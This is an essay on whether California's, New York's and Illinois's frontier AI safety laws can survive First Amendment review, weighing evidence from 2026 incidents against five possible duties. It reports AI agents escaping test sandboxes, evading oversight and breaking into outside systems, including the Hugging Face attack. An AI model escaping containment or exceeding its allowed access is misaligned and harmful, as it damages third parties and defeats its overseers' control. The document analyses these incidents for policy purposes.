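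| SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | "A preventable catastrophe", in a sponsor's words | Claude Mythos Preview's success on the UK's simulated network |

The New York dates come from Pozza, Scott and White (2026), lawyers at Wiley Rein, and the Illinois date comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). On 8 July, two days after Illinois's governor signed SB 315, OpenAI's agents began the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack.

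### How much evidence should lawmakers wait for?

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers. If they act on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, AI's abilities could improve suddenly, leaving society unprepared or making it too late to reduce the risk.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that waiting is the more neglected danger. They value evidence, but think that too high a standard of evidence makes governments systematically overlook some risks. They note that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s. They propose starting with rules that help people find and study AI's risks, and list 15 goals for such rules.

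One reply is that the tobacco comparison is weaker than it seems. By 1964, when the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer, researchers had already found much higher death rates among smokers. Governments were slow to act on strong evidence. The evidence about AI catastrophe is weak enough that experts with no product to sell disagree about it. Demanding more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but it can also be a reasonable response to that disagreement.

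Premature rules also have drawbacks. Newsom worried that SB 1047 would give the public a false sense of security. Akerman reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, similarly said that Illinois's audits could become "process for process's sake".

These objections are much stronger against restrictions on AI than against the rules that Casper and colleagues put first. If a disclosure rule turns out to be unnecessary, companies will have wasted some money on paperwork, but the public will have learned that the risk was smaller than it feared. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a law that starts with transparency to build the evidence for any later regulation.

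The First Amendment requires a state to have some evidence before it compels speech, even if compelling speech would be a sensible way to get that evidence. But the Supreme Court has accepted information-gathering as a legitimate purpose. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), it upheld campaign finance disclosure rules partly because they gathered the data needed to detect violations of contribution limits. Reports required by an AI safety law serve a similar purpose if they help the state detect a developer that is breaking its own safety framework.

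### Can a state use incidents that happened after it passed the law?

The Supreme Court has allowed governments to add later evidence to their case, but not later reasons. Two cases from the 1990s show the difference.

After the Court sent the *Turner* cable television case back for more evidence, the two sides spent 18 months gathering expert studies, cable industry documents and other evidence. In its second decision (1997), the Court looked first at what Congress had known, and then at the new evidence "to supplement the congressional determination". It upheld the law by five votes to four. Some of the new evidence could only have existed after the law took effect. For example, the Court noted that 94.5% of cable systems had not had to drop any programming to comply, which suggested the burden was modest.

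In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), Virginia defended the men-only admissions policy of the Virginia Military Institute, a state college, by arguing that it gave the state's students a more diverse choice of colleges. The Court found no good evidence that Virginia had adopted or kept the policy for that purpose. It held that a state's justification must be genuine, "not hypothesized or invented *post hoc* in response to litigation". The case was about sex discrimination, but the Court repeated the rule for the First Amendment in *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), which involved a football coach who prayed on the field.

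The rule that applies would therefore depend on how a state uses the Hugging Face attack. SB 53's findings mention AI-enabled hacking and loss of control. If California offers the attack as proof that those dangers are real, it is adding evidence for a purpose the legislature already had, as the government did in *Turner*. If California argues that SB 53 exists to stop modest break-ins, a challenger would cite *Virginia*, and the act's billion-dollar threshold would support that challenge.

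New York would have a harder time than California because its finding on catastrophic risk gives no examples, but its act defines that risk to include unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control. Illinois could rely on the same definition, and could also point out that some of the events it needs happened before its governor signed the law. Anthropic's first breach was in April, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 26 May. Lawmakers did not know about either event, but Congress had not seen the industry documents in *Turner* either.

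A later event is especially useful to a state when lawmakers had predicted it. California lawmakers wrote in September 2025 that advanced AI could pose a risk of hacking and loss of control, and ten months later AI agents escaped a sandbox and broke into another company. But the prediction was vague and concerned much larger losses, so a court should treat the attack as only partial confirmation.

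Strict scrutiny might make later evidence harder to use. In *Shaw v. Hunt* (1996), a case about a congressional district that North Carolina drew by race, the Supreme Court required the legislature to have had a strong basis in evidence before it acted. A challenger could ask a court to extend that rule to compelled speech. The argument might fail because the rule comes from race cases, but a state that relied only on 2026 events would be taking a risk.

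The challenger can also use later evidence. In *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the Court said that someone can challenge a law that depends on certain facts by showing that those facts no longer exist. A large laboratory trial in which 2026 models did not help novices would weaken the case for any rule about biological weapons. Evidence that developers had fixed their test environments would weaken the case for rules about break-ins, though less so if the law had pressured them to do it.

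Lawmakers can avoid most of this dispute by holding hearings on the 2026 incidents and then amending the law, which would make the incidents part of the record behind the amended version. New York has already replaced the text of its act once, in just over three months. A new vote would also let lawmakers decide openly whether the law should cover ordinary break-ins.

### Matching the evidence to five duties

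Evidence that is enough to justify requiring a short report from developers may be far too little to justify making them stop completely. The table lists five duties, from the best supported to the worst.

| Duty | Evidence for it | What the state must infer | What a challenger would propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | OpenAI took about a week to link its agents to the Hugging Face attack; two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing | Such incidents will recur and officials can do something useful with reports (small) | Voluntary reports, or a single federal rule |
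| Publish a safety framework and follow it | OpenAI's missed warnings; Anthropic's switched-off filters; both companies' findings on dangerous abilities | Publication makes companies more careful (moderate) | Voluntary publication, or a private filing with the state |
| Hire outside auditors | The same failures, which companies' own staff missed or misjudged | Auditors would have caught them (moderate) | A study of whether such audits are feasible |
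| Adopt safeguards at a capability threshold | Astra's attacks on real software; Anthropic's finding on known weapons | The threshold measures danger and the safeguards reduce it (moderate for hacking, large for biology) | Safeguards for hacking alone, or rules on isolating tests |
| Stop training or releasing models | Completed steps towards a large cyberattack; researchers' warnings | Catastrophe is likely enough, and milder rules would fail (very large) | Any of the duties above, or a temporary hold on one model |

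#### Reporting incidents

The case for reporting rules is strong because the harm has already happened and outsiders were slow to learn about it. Anthropic found its breaches only when it searched for them, months after the first. California says OpenAI is still withholding details. Requiring a confidential report to an agency also burdens speech less than requiring a public statement.

SB 53 makes less use of this evidence than it could. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill originally defined a critical safety incident more broadly, but some categories were narrowed to events that cause actual harm to address opponents' concerns. The California Report had recommended starting with a narrow definition, so that trivial reports would not hide serious ones, and then reviewing it. The July attack is a good reason to review it.

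A challenger would probably point to the federal order requiring AI companies to report security incidents immediately, and argue that a state rule adds nothing. SB 53 partly answers this by letting the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. The state would also have to show that it uses the reports. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's rule requiring charities to disclose their major donors confidentially to the attorney general, partly because his office had hardly used the information in investigations. Reporting AI incidents does not involve the donors' right of private association, but a state that left the reports unread would invite the comparison.

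#### Publishing a framework

SB 53 requires a framework to cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight. OpenAI's agents did something very similar in July, so the attack directly supports that requirement. Anthropic's switched-off filters support the requirement that companies follow the safeguards they describe. That requirement governs conduct more than speech, so a court might uphold it even if it had doubts about requiring publication.

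The evidence is weakest on whether publishing safety policies helps. Anthropic had published its policy for years before it found that its filters had been off, and publication did not prevent the lapse. A state could argue that SB 53 adds a legal duty to comply, which a voluntary policy lacked, and makes a company explain any major change to its framework within 30 days. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, for example, outsiders could read the new policy and criticise it. But nobody has yet shown that public criticism makes developers safer. A study comparing developers before and after SB 53 took effect would test this.

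#### Outside audits

California removed an independent audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, so only Illinois requires such audits. The 2026 record shows why a state might want outside checks. OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue after an alert, and Anthropic's bioweapon filters stayed off for months.

An auditor might not have done better. SB 315's auditors will check once a year whether a company complies with the act, and a flaw in a software service could easily appear and cause damage between audits. METR and Redwood's investigation was valuable, but it happened after the attack and on terms that OpenAI set.

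The CCIA wanted Illinois to study the question first, as it says Virginia and Connecticut did, because Illinois had no established standards or qualified evaluators for such audits. That is a reasonable alternative, and a challenger would certainly mention it. The state could reply that audits do not begin until 2028. A challenger might also object to publishing the auditor's criticisms, which are closer to opinion than a company's account of its own procedures. But public companies already publish their accountants' opinions, and few people regard that as compelled advocacy.

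#### Safeguards tied to a threshold

None of the three state laws tells a developer which safeguards to install. A law that did would need evidence that its threshold picks out dangerous models and that the safeguards work. For hacking, the first point is fairly well proven, because Astra broke into copies of real software. For biology, the state could cite Anthropic's finding and OpenAI's precautionary designation, while a challenger could cite the only large trial.

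The developer's own finding is also an awkward basis for a legal duty. If a "Critical" rating legally required a company to spend money, the company would have a reason to decide that its model fell just short, and developers already revise their thresholds often. Bommasani and colleagues think that test results may be a sensible basis for rules about misuse, but they note that a company gets those results only after building the model, so it cannot know in advance which rules will apply. Having an outside body run the tests would reduce the incentive to understate a model's capabilities, but companies still would not know the rules in advance.

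The type of safeguard matters as much as the evidence. A rule that a model must refuse certain questions would regulate its output and could face strict scrutiny. A rule that companies must isolate hacking tests from the internet, monitor the agents and stop the tests if the agents escape would mostly regulate conduct, so a state might not have to meet any First Amendment standard. The July incidents also support this substantive rule best, because OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's models all reached real systems from test environments that should have contained them. Companies could object that they have since improved their tests, and regulators would need to update technical requirements as methods change.

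#### Bans on release or training

A general ban would need evidence that catastrophe is likely enough to justify stopping products that millions of people use, and that no milder rule would be enough. The incidents don't show that catastrophe is that likely, and states have barely tried milder rules. New York dropped even a narrower ban, on releasing unreasonably risky models, when it rewrote the RAISE Act.

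People who favour a ban can fairly answer that the evidence they need might not exist until the catastrophe happens. This is the strongest use of the evidence dilemma and a serious argument for lawmakers. It is less useful in court, because a lawyer could make the same argument about any imagined disaster, and the state would still have to show that this one is plausible. Courts have not settled whether training or releasing a model is speech, so a ban might face only lenient review, but a state could not count on that.

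The evidence better supports a temporary hold on a particular model. In July 2026, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service, and agents soon escaped again. An official with the power to order a pause until OpenAI had fixed the flaw would have had specific evidence of danger, and the order would have affected one company for perhaps a few weeks.

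### How reporting duties build the record for later laws

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. The attorney general must produce a similar summary of reports from whistleblowers. These will be the first official counts of their kind in the United States. A legislature that wanted stricter rules could cite them instead of relying on what companies choose to publish.

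The first summaries may report few or no incidents, because the definition leaves out most near misses. Even in a year with several serious break-ins, the state could have no qualifying incidents to review. A challenger would then cite the zero as official evidence that nothing serious had happened. California should therefore publish the definition beside the number and, ideally, list the incidents it learned of that the act does not cover.

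SB 53 lets the attorney general and the emergency office send legislators the full reports, not just the summaries, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. But a court can weigh a confidential report only if the state shows it to the court, probably under seal. Even then, the court might decide the case without relying on it, as the Supreme Court did with the classified evidence in the TikTok case. A state that expects a lawsuit should publish as much of the detail as it safely can.

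The three states also differ in what their officials may recommend. In New York, the responsible office must report annually from 2028. It can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and can propose changes to the act. The Illinois bill has similar wording, with a first report due by 1 January 2029. California's Department of Technology must review recent evidence every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can recommend changes only to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers that the act covers. Because this excludes the definition of a critical safety incident, a legislator who wants California to count near misses will have to propose that change without a recommendation from the department.
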